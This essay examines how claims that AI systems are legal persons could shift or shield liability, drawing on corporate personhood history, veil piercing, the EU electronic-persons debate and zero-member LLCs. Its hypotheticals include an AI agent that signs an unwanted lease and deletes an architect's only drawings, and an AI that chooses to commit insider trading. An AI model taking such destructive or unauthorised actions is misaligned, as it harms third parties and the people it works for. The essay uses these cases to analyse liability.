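# How claims of AI personhood can shift or shield responsibility for harm

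## What a legal person is, and who answers when an AI system causes harm

Legal personhood is the status of being able to hold rights or owe duties in one's own name. Humans, companies and states have this status, but artificial intelligence (AI) systems do not. AI systems now sign contracts, spend money and alter files with little human direction, however, and people have begun to describe them in terms that lawyers otherwise keep for persons, saying that a system acted by itself, learned the behaviour by itself, has rights or is a separate legal entity. Any such statement is a personhood claim, even if it does not contain the word "person". A personhood claim can change who bears the loss when an AI system causes harm.

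Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, to cut its storage costs. The agent signs a ten-year lease on a warehouse the company cannot use. Then, to clear space on a cloud drive the company shares with an architect, it deletes the only copies of her drawings. Redoing them will cost $400,000.

Several parties might pay for the drawings. They include the developer, which built the AI system, and the deployer, here the freight company, which put it to use. The user, an employee who typed the instruction, might in principle owe something too. An insurer may pay on behalf of any of them, but normally only if its customer is liable and the policy covers the event. If none of them pays, the architect bears the loss, because the law by default leaves a loss with the person who suffered it until that person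 proves a legal reason to shift it to someone else.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that the State of California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

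### Persons in law

A court deciding whether something is a person asks which legal positions it holds, whereas philosophers usually ask whether it can reason about right and wrong, or whether it matters morally. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) describes two established groups of legal persons. Natural persons are human beings, from birth. Juristic persons, also called artificial persons, are non-human entities, such as companies, that the law treats as persons for practical purposes.

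The most common definition of a legal person is anything that holds, or can hold, a legal right or duty. Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, finds this yes-or-no test too coarse. Slaves in the United States before the Civil War, for example, could not make enforceable contracts, yet prosecutors could charge them with crimes and they could appeal their convictions. Kurki proposes that personhood, like ownership, is a bundle of separable positions, and that a legal person holds many of them but need not hold all. A newborn can hold the passive ones, but the active ones require the ability to manage one's own affairs or answer for one's conduct.

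Four cases show how far the positions come apart.

| Position | Infant | Company | Enslaved person in the antebellum US | AI system today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of its own interests | Yes | Yes for property; it has no body to protect | Weak | No |
| Owning property | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Making contracts | Through a representative | Yes | No | Not in its own name |
| Going to court | Through a representative | Yes | Could appeal a conviction | No |
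| Being liable | No | Yes | Yes, for crimes | No |

A legislature could therefore give an AI system one of these positions and withhold the rest. In an earlier book chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), Kurki imagines a Robot Welfare Act that forbids gratuitous cruelty to household robots. If the robots matter morally, the Act gives them a right. It does not let them own anything, sign anything or pay anyone, and Kurki doubts that it makes them legal persons.

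For the victim of a harm, the combination of rights and duties an AI system holds matters more than whether it is called a legal person. The 2019 chapter points out that an AI system could be liable for a civil wrong only if it could also own property. Otherwise, the architect in the example might win $400,000 from the freight company's agent and collect nothing, because the agent would be judgment-proof, meaning it would have too few assets to pay. Kurki also imagines a system with the fullest bundle of rights and duties, which trades shares in its own name, calculates that insider trading is worth the risk, gets caught, and pays both the fines and the compensation. The system's designers pay nothing, but that is a further legal choice, because making a system liable does not in itself release the people behind it. Kurki notes that the law could also hold programmers and owners responsible,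 certainly where they meant to create a system that commits crimes.

Kurki concedes that the bundle theory leaves no sharp line between persons and everything else. Raffael Fasel, one of its critics, would keep a simpler test and tie personhood to fundamental rights. The lack of a sharp line matters little when deciding who pays. A court hearing the architect's claim needs to know whether a particular defendant can owe this debt and has the means to pay it, and it can settle that without a general theory of persons.

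### Whether any country treats an AI system as a person

No legal system is known to treat an AI system as a legal person. Blycha and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that legal personhood "has not (yet) been ascribed to any AI or other autonomous system". They are promoting their own registration scheme for AI agents, but this statement does not depend on it.

The closest thing to an exception is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which runs partly on software rules recorded on a blockchain. Wyoming has let DAOs form as limited liability companies since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a law recognising them in 2022. In both places the legal person is the organisation, not the software inside it, and people still have to register the organisation and take some part in it.

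Argentina may go further with a law for "non-human corporations" proposed by President Javier Milei's government, but press accounts of the text conflict. In July, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. A month later, iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the original text had no such requirement, and that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, had promised to add a responsible person, which could be a human being or another company. The difference matters to victims because a company with almost no money could fill the role. The proposal was still a bill in late September, according to a news agency report carried by ABC Color as *Milei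 y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026).

*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the *California Law Review*, notes that the US states of Idaho and Utah have enacted laws declaring that AI is not a legal person. These laws change little for now. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* observes that AI systems already had no rights or responsibilities, and that the laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative.

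### How a victim can recover today

Since the AI system cannot be a defendant, every claim has to be brought against a human being or an organisation. A company is liable only if the victim can prove a case. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) overstates this liability when it says that AI systems count as tools and "the companies creating them are on the hook". Brakel writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI personhood. Victims usually have to prove their case by one of four routes, whose details vary by country but whose outlines are widely shared.

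Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. The architect must prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, that it took less care than a reasonable person would have, that this failure caused her loss, and that the loss was of a foreseeable kind. She has a decent argument against the freight company, because it gave an agent permission to delete files on a shared drive with no backup and no human check. The company will reply that nobody could have predicted what the agent did. Blycha and colleagues answer that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it came about need not be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Britain's House of Lords allowed a boy to recover damages for burns from a paraffin lamp that had exploded in an unexpected way, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamp unattended. Blycha and colleagues add that published incidents of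 agents exceeding their instructions have put deployers on notice. This is their own inference from general principles, though a persuasive one. The architect may also struggle to recover for the drawings, because courts differ on whether deleted files are damaged property or a purely financial loss, which negligence law often does not compensate.

Product liability makes the manufacturer or seller of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under strict product liability, she need not prove that anyone was careless, which helps when a system's inner workings are hard to reconstruct. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Blycha and colleagues note that a court deciding whether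 a product is defective under the directive considers its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive would still not help the architect, because it compensates for lost data only if the data had no professional use. In the United States, whether software is a "product" remains in dispute.

Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong, most often an employer for an employee's. The architect would have to show that the employee committed a wrong, that the employee worked for the freight company or had a similar relationship with it, and that the wrong was closely connected with the job. She need not show any fault in the company itself. Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI systems because software is not a legal person and so cannot commit the wrong. If the employee gave a sensible instruction, there may be no human wrongdoer either.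 A related argument had some success in *Mobley v Workday* (2024), where a federal court in California allowed a claim that the company supplying an AI tool for screening job applicants, rather than the tool itself, had acted as the employer's agent.

A contract claim requires a valid agreement with the defendant, a breach of it, and a resulting loss. The architect has no agreement with the freight company or the developer, so she probably cannot sue either in contract, but the landlord of the unwanted warehouse clearly can sue the freight company. If a human employee had signed the lease, a court would ask whether the employee had authority, either because the company had granted it or because the company's words or conduct led the landlord reasonably to rely on it. An AI system cannot be an agent in this sense because the law requires an agent to be a person. Courts can reach much the same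 result by treating the system as an instrument through which the company contracts. Blycha and colleagues read *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal about automated cryptocurrency trades, as holding a business to what its algorithm did whether or not any human had foreseen the particular transactions. The freight company would then owe the rent. It might recover some of that money from the developer if the developer broke a promise about how the agent would perform and the terms of service do not exclude or cap the claim.

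### How personhood claims enter a dispute

Each route gives a defendant something to contest, and personhood claims supply some of the arguments. They come in four kinds.

A separate-entity claim is the claim that an AI system is, or ought to be, a legal entity that answers for itself, which would make the system the defendant. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a customer, was in effect such an entity. The tribunal called the submission "remarkable" and held the airline responsible.

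A company making an agency claim accepts that it is the right defendant but denies that the harm was its doing, arguing that the system acted by itself. In court this becomes the autonomy defence. It bears on causation and, in a vicarious liability case, on whether any human committed a wrong.

The learning claim is that the system picked up the behaviour from data or experience, so the developer did not put it there and could not have predicted it. This matters for foreseeability in negligence, and for whether the defect existed when the product left its maker. Some writers conclude that such harms fall into a responsibility gap, where nobody can fairly be held responsible.

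Rights claims can end a case before anyone examines the facts. American companies facing lawsuits over chatbot conversations have raised free-speech defences. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* argues that these defences imply something very close to AI personhood. That may be an overstatement, because a company can base the defence on its own freedom of speech, or on its users' freedom to read, without attributing any right to the chatbot.

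Any of the four can shift responsibility to someone or something else, shield a party from claims, or do both. Suppose a new law makes the freight company's agent a legal person with $10,000 in an account. If the architect may sue the agent as well as the company, she loses nothing and gains a second defendant, though one with little money. If she may sue only the agent, responsibility has shifted to the agent, the company is shielded, and she bears at least $390,000 of the loss herself. The two effects can also occur separately. If a developer persuades a court to blame the deployer's settings, responsibility shifts, but the architect still has a company to sue. A developer that defeats a lawsuit on free-speech grounds is shielded without anyone else becoming liable.

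Brakel reports that supporters of AI personhood hope AI systems could "absorb liability for actions that no human directly intended", so that there is always someone to sue. Brakel fears that a firm would set up an AI entity, have it take risks the firm itself would avoid, and let it fail. Both accounts involve the same legal device, but they differ in how much money the entity holds and whether the firm remains liable alongside it. Similar questions have arisen throughout the history of the limited liability company.

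A claim of AI personhood can shift or shield responsibility for harm whatever the person making it believes. Brakel accuses campaigners for AI rights of presenting "corporate risk management as civil rights advocacy", but offers no evidence that they are insincere. Some people's attachment to these systems is clearly real. More than a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had retired. A mourner at that funeral and a defence lawyer seeking to have a lawsuit dismissed could both ask a court to rule that an AI system has rights of its own. If the court did so for the mourner's reasons, the lawyer could cite the ruling in a later case.

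## What corporate personhood did to responsibility

A medieval merchant who could not pay a debt could lose everything he owned, and so could his partners. Shareholders in a modern company can normally lose only what they invested. Courts and legislatures made this change over several centuries, mostly for reasons that had little to do with people injured by businesses, but it affected those people too.

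### From the abbey to the one-man company

*Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) traces corporate personhood to Roman law, which let towns and religious bodies act as single legal parties. Thirteenth-century Church lawyers developed the idea as *persona ficta*, or fictional person, which historians usually credit to Pope Innocent IV. An abbey kept its land and debts even as its monks died and were replaced, so creditors pursued the abbey's property rather than the monks. Innocent also saw that a fictional person was hard to punish. He reasoned that the Church could not excommunicate a body without a soul, though it could still excommunicate any member who had done wrong.

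Trading companies used the same device for commerce. Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 so that merchants could pool their money for voyages too long and risky for an ordinary partnership. The company owned property, made contracts and went to court in its own name. Its members still bore some financial risk, because many charters of the period let a company demand more money from its members when it ran short.

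A corporate charter was a grant from the state, but it was unclear whether the state could take it back. In 1816 New Hampshire rewrote the royal charter of Dartmouth College to bring the college under public control, and the trustees sued. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the US Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbade the state to impair. Chief Justice John Marshall called a corporation an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law", yet the ruling protected the corporation from the legislature that now governed it. The case did not change who was liable for a corporation's debts, but it limited a legislature's power to correct a mistake later. Justice Joseph Story wrote in a separate opinion that a state could avoid this limit by reserving the power to amend a charter when it granted one, and states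 soon did so routinely.

For a long time, each company generally needed its own charter or statute. New York let manufacturers incorporate by filing a certificate from 1811, and Britain opened a public register in 1844 and added limited liability in 1855. *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* (Scherer, 2016) gives the standard explanation of why limited liability spread. People who could lose their homes over a company's debts would invest only where they could watch the business closely, so companies had few owners and struggled to raise money for large projects. Once investors could lose no more than the price of their shares, strangers to the business could invest too.

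Some legislatures gave shareholders only partial protection from liability. California made shareholders pay a proportionate part of their company's debts until 1931. Under double liability, which lasted into the 1930s, shareholders in American national banks could lose their investment and then owe the same amount again. These companies and banks still had plenty of shareholders, so legal personhood does not require limited liability in its modern form.

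Asset partitioning separates a company's assets from its owners' assets, so that each can be used to pay different debts. A bank can protect itself by studying the accounts before it lends, charging more interest or asking the owner for a personal guarantee. A pedestrian hit by a company's van had no chance to take such precautions. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) argue in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the usual defences of limited liability fail when the creditor is an accident victim, though they would keep it as the basic rule for creditors who chose to deal with the company.

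*Salomon v Salomon* (1897) extended this separation to a company that one man almost wholly owned. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a company with seven shareholders, the legal minimum: himself, his wife and five of their children. He held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares. The company also owed him £10,000 of the purchase price, and because this debt was secured on its assets, it ranked ahead of what the company owed its ordinary suppliers. When the company failed, the secured debt absorbed what was left and the suppliers got nothing. The lower courts thought that the company was merely acting for Salomon and that he should pay. The House of Lords unanimously disagreed, because Salomon had registered the company properly and it was therefore a separate legal person, whose debts were not his. Legislatures had justified limited liability by the needs of large enterprises with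 many investors, but after this ruling a single trader could have it too.

### How companies acquired rights

Companies won many of their rights against the state through lawsuits, and U.S. courts barely discussed one of the most important of these rights. California let most property owners, but not railroads, deduct their mortgages before paying tax. In *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886), the railroad argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which was adopted after the Civil War to protect freed slaves and promises every "person" the equal protection of the laws. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroad because the state had wrongly included its fences in the tax assessment, and did not decide the constitutional question.

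The court reporter, Bancroft Davis, nevertheless printed a headnote, an introductory summary, above the opinion. It recorded Chief Justice Morrison Waite's remark that the justices all believed the amendment applied to corporations and did not wish to hear argument about it. A headnote has no legal force, but within three years the Court was citing the case as authority that the amendment applied to corporations, though no opinion in the case had explained or defended that position.

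The Court did give reasons in two later cases, both decided by five votes to four. *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010) struck down a federal ban on companies spending their own money to support or oppose candidates independently of a campaign. The majority reasoned that people do not lose their freedom of speech when they associate as a corporation. *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014) held that a religious freedom statute allowed closely held companies to refuse, on religious grounds, to insure their employees for certain contraceptives. The majority treated the company's rights as a way to protect its owners.

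A group of law professors had argued in a brief to the Court that Hobby Lobby's owners wanted to be treated as separate from the company when it owed money but as identical to it when it objected to a regulation. The criticism is fair, although a legislature may have good reasons to separate people from a company for one purpose and join them for another. The ruling also affected who might pay for the contraceptives, since the majority suggested that insurers or the government could cover them instead.

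None of these decisions excused a company from compensating someone it had injured. Scherer thinks *Citizens United* was a horrible decision but still considers corporate personhood a sound idea. These views are consistent because the right to spend money on elections and the capacity to be sued are separate items in the bundle of positions that Kurki describes. But rights and liabilities can expand at different rates, and in the American cases corporations gained rights without a matching increase in what their owners owed.

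### Making companies and their owners pay

Other legal changes shifted some of the cost back, and vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, probably shifted the most. A company acts through people, so without this rule it could have escaped most negligence claims. The employee at fault also remained liable, as did any director who personally took part, because limited liability protects people only as owners.

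Criminal law followed in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). An assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers, and a jury convicted both him and the railroad. The railroad argued that a fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. It held that Congress could attribute to a company what its employees did within their authority, since otherwise many offences would go unpunished. The railroad's fine was $108,000 and the manager's was $6,000.

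Legislatures also began to require insurance for activities that predictably hurt people, such as driving. Compulsory insurance leaves limited liability intact but guarantees that a victim can collect something. Finally, in exceptional cases, a court may pierce the corporate veil, making the owners pay the company's debts despite limited liability. Judges usually look for an owner who treated the company's money as his own or used the company to deceive people. It is less clear what they should do about an owner who follows every formality but keeps too little money in the company.

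### A taxi fleet in ten companies

That problem reached New York's highest court after a taxi hit John Walkovszky. The taxi's owner was one of ten companies organised by Carlton, each of which had two cabs. Each cab carried the state's minimum liability insurance of $10,000. Judge Keating, dissenting in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, noted that the companies had no assets apart from the cabs, which were apparently mortgaged. Their taxi licences, called medallions, were valuable, but city law appeared to prevent anyone from seizing them to pay damages. Beyond the insurance, Walkovszky could collect only from the value of two cabs, less any mortgage debt, instead of the twenty he could have claimed against if one company had owned the whole fleet.

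Walkovszky sued all ten companies and Carlton personally. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the court dismissed the claim against Carlton by five votes to two. Judge Fuld's majority opinion separated two arguments that the complaint had combined. Walkovszky could argue that the ten companies were fragments of a "larger corporate combine" that really ran the business, in which case all ten might have to pay. Or he could argue that the company was a "dummy" for Carlton, who was really running the business for himself. Only the second argument would make Carlton personally liable, and the complaint did not allege the facts to support it, such as Carlton moving personal funds in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. The majority thought that if the compulsory insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

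Keating thought Carlton had deliberately given the companies too little capital and drained off their income. Carlton argued that he had bought all the insurance the law required. Keating answered that the legislature had set the minimum for people who could afford no more, and had assumed that owners with substantial assets would buy extra cover to protect those assets. An owner who splits a fleet among separate companies has already protected his assets, so he has no reason to buy the extra cover. Keating would have made active shareholders pay if such a company began with too little capital to cover the accidents that were certain to happen. He would have spared owners whose business could not afford higher premiums or had run into unexpected trouble. His reading makes better sense of the insurance law, but judges would have to decide after an accident how much capital the company should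 have started with.

Walkovszky amended his complaint to allege that Carlton and the others were running the fleet in their individual capacities. In 1968 the New York Appellate Division, a lower appeal court, allowed the amended complaint to proceed by four votes to one in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, but Walkovszky still had to prove the allegation.

The arrangement was not unusual. A New York trial court had already described a larger one in *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), where the owners had formed 150 taxi companies. The company responsible for the accident had two cabs worth $2,300 each and a bond that guaranteed up to $5,000 for injury to one person. Someone with crippling injuries could therefore recover at most $9,600. *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) reports that forty years later, owners of large New York fleets were still dividing them into companies with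 two or three medallions each. By then a medallion was worth about $275,000, but owners often borrowed so much against it that little value remained for a victim who tried to seize it.

Che and Spier use a simplified taxi business to show why this is hard to fix. The owner borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and earns $200 from the cab. An accident would cause $1,000 of harm. Precautions that cost the owner $18 in effort would reduce the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%.

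If the lender has first claim on the medallion, the loan is safe and carries no interest. An accident costs the owner the $200 of earnings, so halving the risk is worth $20 to him, and he takes the precautions. If the law instead puts victims ahead of the lender, the lender demands about 11% interest to cover the risk of not being repaid. The owner then has only $167 to lose, so halving the risk is worth $16.70, and he does not take them. A third owner borrows against the earnings as well as the medallion, spends the cash, and has nothing to lose. The final column follows from their figures.

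| Arrangement | Victim recovers after an accident | Chance of an accident | Average loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender first, loan of $300 | $200 | 10% | $80 |
| Victims first | $500 | 20% | $100 |
| Lender first, loan against everything | $0 | 20% | $200 |

Che and Spier conclude that lenders should be paid before victims up to a fixed limit, and after them for anything above it. The numbers in the example are invented, and putting victims first could turn out better with different ones. But the example shows that a rule that gives each victim more money can still leave victims as a group worse off if it weakens the owner's reasons to be careful.

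### How often courts pierce the veil

*Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) is the best-known count of how often American courts pierce the veil. According to a summary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, *Alter Ego Piercing the Mists of Metaphor*, courts did so in 40.18% of 1,600 reported decisions up to 1985, and Californian courts did so 45% of the time. McPherson and Raja (2010) re-examined Thompson's factors and found no significant downward trend.

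The forty per cent figure, which seems high for an exceptional remedy, covers only disputes that reached a reported decision. It leaves out cases that settled and victims whose lawyers advised them not to pursue the owner. An injured person's chance of reaching an owner's money could therefore be far lower.

Researchers also disagree about who benefits. Thompson found that people suing over contracts succeeded more often than accident victims, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were protecting people who never chose to deal with the company. Oh (2010), in *Veil-Piercing*, found that accident and injury claims did better than contract claims, and that claims involving fraud did best. Oh was surprised to find individual shareholders at greater risk than corporate groups. Groups can be very hard to hold liable. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the subject of a history also called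 *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (2015), the English Court of Appeal refused to look past an asbestos manufacturer's subsidiaries and hold the parent liable to American claimants with industrial diseases.

Gevurtz (2025), in *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?*, concluded that in about three-quarters of the cases where judges pierced the veil, they could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly removed the company's assets. Gevurtz uses this to defend the doctrine against the charge that it is irrational. The finding is less encouraging for accident victims, because an owner can keep a company poor without lying or improperly taking money out.

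### Whether protection makes owners less careful

Hansmann and Kraakman explain why limited liability should affect owners' decisions even before an accident happens. They predict that an owner who cannot lose more than the company's assets will spend too little on safety and find dangerous businesses too attractive. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, tested the first prediction on industrial pollution.

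The US Superfund law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) make the owners or operators of a toxic site pay for cleaning it up. The average cleanup costs $43 million, enough to bankrupt many subsidiaries, so it matters whether the parent company has to pay the rest. Before 1998, the federal appeals courts disagreed about when it did. In seven of the eleven regional circuits, a parent could be liable for controlling its subsidiary or, in some, just for having the power to control it. The other four required veil piercing, in which a court disregards the legal separation between the two companies. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. A parent now pays only if a court pierces the veil or the parent itself operated the polluting facility.

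The ruling gave parent companies new protection in seven circuits and changed little in the other four, so Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups between 1994 and 2003. Their data came from the reports that plants must file with the EPA for each toxic chemical, and covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They controlled for changes over time that affected a whole parent company or all plants using a given chemical.

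In the five years after *Bestfoods*, ground pollution from the newly protected plants rose by about 5–9% relative to the others. These plants also became 15–17% less likely to change their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from spending less on prevention rather than making more goods. The effect was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay their debts, where a parent's protection is worth most. Investors apparently noticed too, as shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1% more than expected around the oral argument in the case.

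This is the strongest evidence here that shielding an owner changes conduct. The plants reported their own emissions, but the EPA audits the figures and penalises false reports rather than high emissions. The size of the effect is harder to generalise. *Bestfoods* altered one kind of liability while other pollution rules stayed in force, and a broader shield could have a larger effect.

A company can also move dangerous work to someone else. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied this for work that causes disease many years later, by which time a small firm may have closed. They analysed the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies handing over risky activities.

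Hansmann and Kraakman cite the study behind that figure in support of their argument, but point out that it does not separate independent small firms from subsidiaries of larger ones. Small firms might also have entered hazardous industries for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. Later evidence is mixed. Che and Spier mention a study by Brooks in which oil companies responded to greater liability by bringing more of the work in-house. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compares American states with different pollution laws, found that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of toxic releases. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Some dangerous work therefore probably moves to firms that cannot pay for the harm, but how much is uncertain.

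Competitors also bear the cost. LoPucki argues in *Against Limited Liability* that a properly insured business is at a disadvantage against one that is not.

### Whether an AI system resembles a company

Supporters of AI personhood often treat the company as a precedent, since the law created one artificial person for convenience and could create another. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, agrees that a state could do so but argues that the comparison fails. A company is a group of people to whom its decisions can be traced, whereas an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour even its makers may be unable to explain. Chesterman warns that if an AI system were a legal person, its makers could use it to avoid responsibility. The manufacturer of a self-driving car could tell an injured pedestrian to claim against the car, which might own nothing. Baeyaert draws a similar contrast,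 noting that a company's directors and officers have legal duties of their own.

People who act for a corporation can be held responsible themselves. In *New York Central* the court could fine the manager as well as the railroad, and for many offences a court today could send such a person to prison. A careless taxi driver is personally liable no matter how the fleet's owner has arranged his companies. If software drives the taxi, there is no driver to sue, and a victim has to find an earlier careless decision by whoever built the software or put it on the road.

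The best reply to Chesterman draws on the same cases. Creditors could easily identify Salomon and Carlton as the people behind their companies, but could not make them pay because the law separated their money from the companies'. Accident victims got paid when there was insurance, when the company had assets, or when the law also held someone else liable. A legislature could require all three for an AI system with its own legal entity. Chesterman comes close to accepting this, allowing that corporate structures "could be created for AI systems" if any limit on liability is transparent and the usual company rules apply.

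Scherer suggests that limited liability might help AI develop as it helped industry. Under strict product liability, a developer may have to pay for behaviour that a system learned after it was sold and out of the developer's control. Scherer compares this with the old position of business partners, who were liable for debts they had no part in creating, and worries that developers will respond by making systems that learn less. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because limited liability was meant to attract investors who did not run the business. A developer decides how a system learns, how thoroughly to test it and whether to release it, so its role is closer to a manager's than a shareholder's. Managers have always been liable for their own wrongs.

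The reply to Chesterman is therefore good on compensation, provided the developer and deployer remain liable for what they did themselves, but weaker on deterrence. A fine influences a company because its shareholders lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. An AI system has no savings or career of its own, and whether the prospect of a fine would change its behaviour depends largely on how its developer trained it.

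## Giving an AI system its own legal entity

In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution asking the European Commission to consider a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make them "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, because only the Commission can propose EU laws. But it brought into politics an idea that law professors had discussed since at least 1992.

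### Electronic persons

The Parliament reasoned that a robot becomes less of a simple tool as its autonomy grows, so the ordinary rules might leave no one liable. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) says that when an object causes harm, the law normally either traces the harm to a person, such as the manufacturer of a product or the owner of an animal, or treats it as an act of God and leaves the victim to bear the loss. An electronic person would give the victim someone to sue where no human or company was liable.

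The same resolution listed other options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the fund. Insurance and a fund can pay victims whether or not the robot is a legal person. Without either, an electronic person could be liable for all the harm it caused but have no money to compensate victims.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter against the proposal. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and denied that victims would be unable to prove who was liable. They also rejected each legal model for a robot's status. They argued that a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights. Neither a company nor a trust would suit a robot that was supposed to answer for itself, they said, because a company has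 people who represent and direct it and a trust has a trustee. The point about companies is true of companies as they now exist, and it is a good reason to require a human representative, but it does not prove that a legislature could not create a robot entity without one.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, a computer scientist and two lawyers, had made a more detailed case against legal personhood for robots in 2017. They accepted that a legislature could make a robot a legal person, since the law confers legal personality for its own purposes. But they objected that legal duties mean little if nobody can enforce them. An electronic person could have rights against human beings from the start, while the people it injured would have to find out who represented it, which court could hear the case and whether it had any money.

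Bryson and her co-authors expected people to abuse a robot's legal personhood by giving it the work most likely to end in a lawsuit, shielding themselves from liability. They also worried about robots that nobody was instructing when the harm occurred. A court that set aside such a robot's legal personhood to reach whoever was behind it might find no one. The law could require the robot's makers to fund an account for it, but the money could run out. A human who cannot pay may still have to apologise or go to prison, and neither would mean much for a robot.

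"Of, for, and by the people: the legal lacuna of synthetic persons" uses the International Tin Council as its main precedent. A group of states created the Council by treaty to support the price of tin. The price collapsed in 1985, and the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords held that their contracts were with the Council alone. The judges had no precedent for holding the members of such a body liable for its debts, so governments that could easily have paid owed nothing. In the 1920s, by contrast, arbitrators hearing a claim on behalf of the Cayuga Indians did look past the legal form, because the treaty that gave them their powers required them to apply principles of fairness.

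The Tin Council's creditors lost because lawmakers had created a legal person without saying when its members would have to pay. Lawmakers creating electronic persons could avoid that omission. Bryson and her co-authors conceded that very careful planning might make robots accountable, but they doubted that the benefits would justify the risk.

EU bodies sided with the critics. The Commission's AI strategy, published later in April 2018, did not propose electronic persons. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission on liability concluded that people or existing legal entities could be held responsible for almost all the harm that autonomous systems cause. It also noted that an electronic person would need its own funds, that these funds would in effect cap what victims could recover, and that victims would then try to pierce an "electronic veil". The Parliament dropped the idea in October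 2020, stating in a new resolution on liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies that provide and deploy AI systems.

### A company with no members

An AI system might not need a new kind of personhood if it could use an existing one. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, noted that software could now hold and spend digital money without a bank account in anyone's name. Bayern suggested placing such software in a limited liability company, or LLC, an American form of business. An LLC's owners, called members, have limited liability and can write most of the company's internal rules in a private contract called the operating agreement.

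Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, gives the procedure:

1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company takes whatever actions a particular piece of software determines.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the company.
4. The founder resigns, leaving the company with no members.

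The company can still own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but nobody inside it can overrule the software. The software does not have to be intelligent; a program that brokers cloud storage would do, as long as a court could verify its output. Bayern suggests that the founder put a lawyer on retainer in advance, so that the company does not lose lawsuits by failing to respond.

The legal dispute is about the founder's resignation. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, points out that the operating agreement can change this default. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement provides, and Virginia sets no default limit. Lawmakers allowed companies without members for modest purposes,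 such as the "shelf" company, which someone registers in advance and keeps until it is needed.

Scherer considers corporate personhood a sound idea but does not think it extends to giving an AI system its own legal entity. According to Bayern, Scherer relies on New York's statutory definition of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". On that reading, a company that loses its last member would stop being an LLC. Scherer also expects courts to reject the arrangement as absurd, even if the statute's wording allows it.

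Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute expressly provides for a period with no members. To answer the charge of absurdity, he imagines a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and object. Bayern asks what wrong they have suffered, and whether the court should give the seller both the house and the money.

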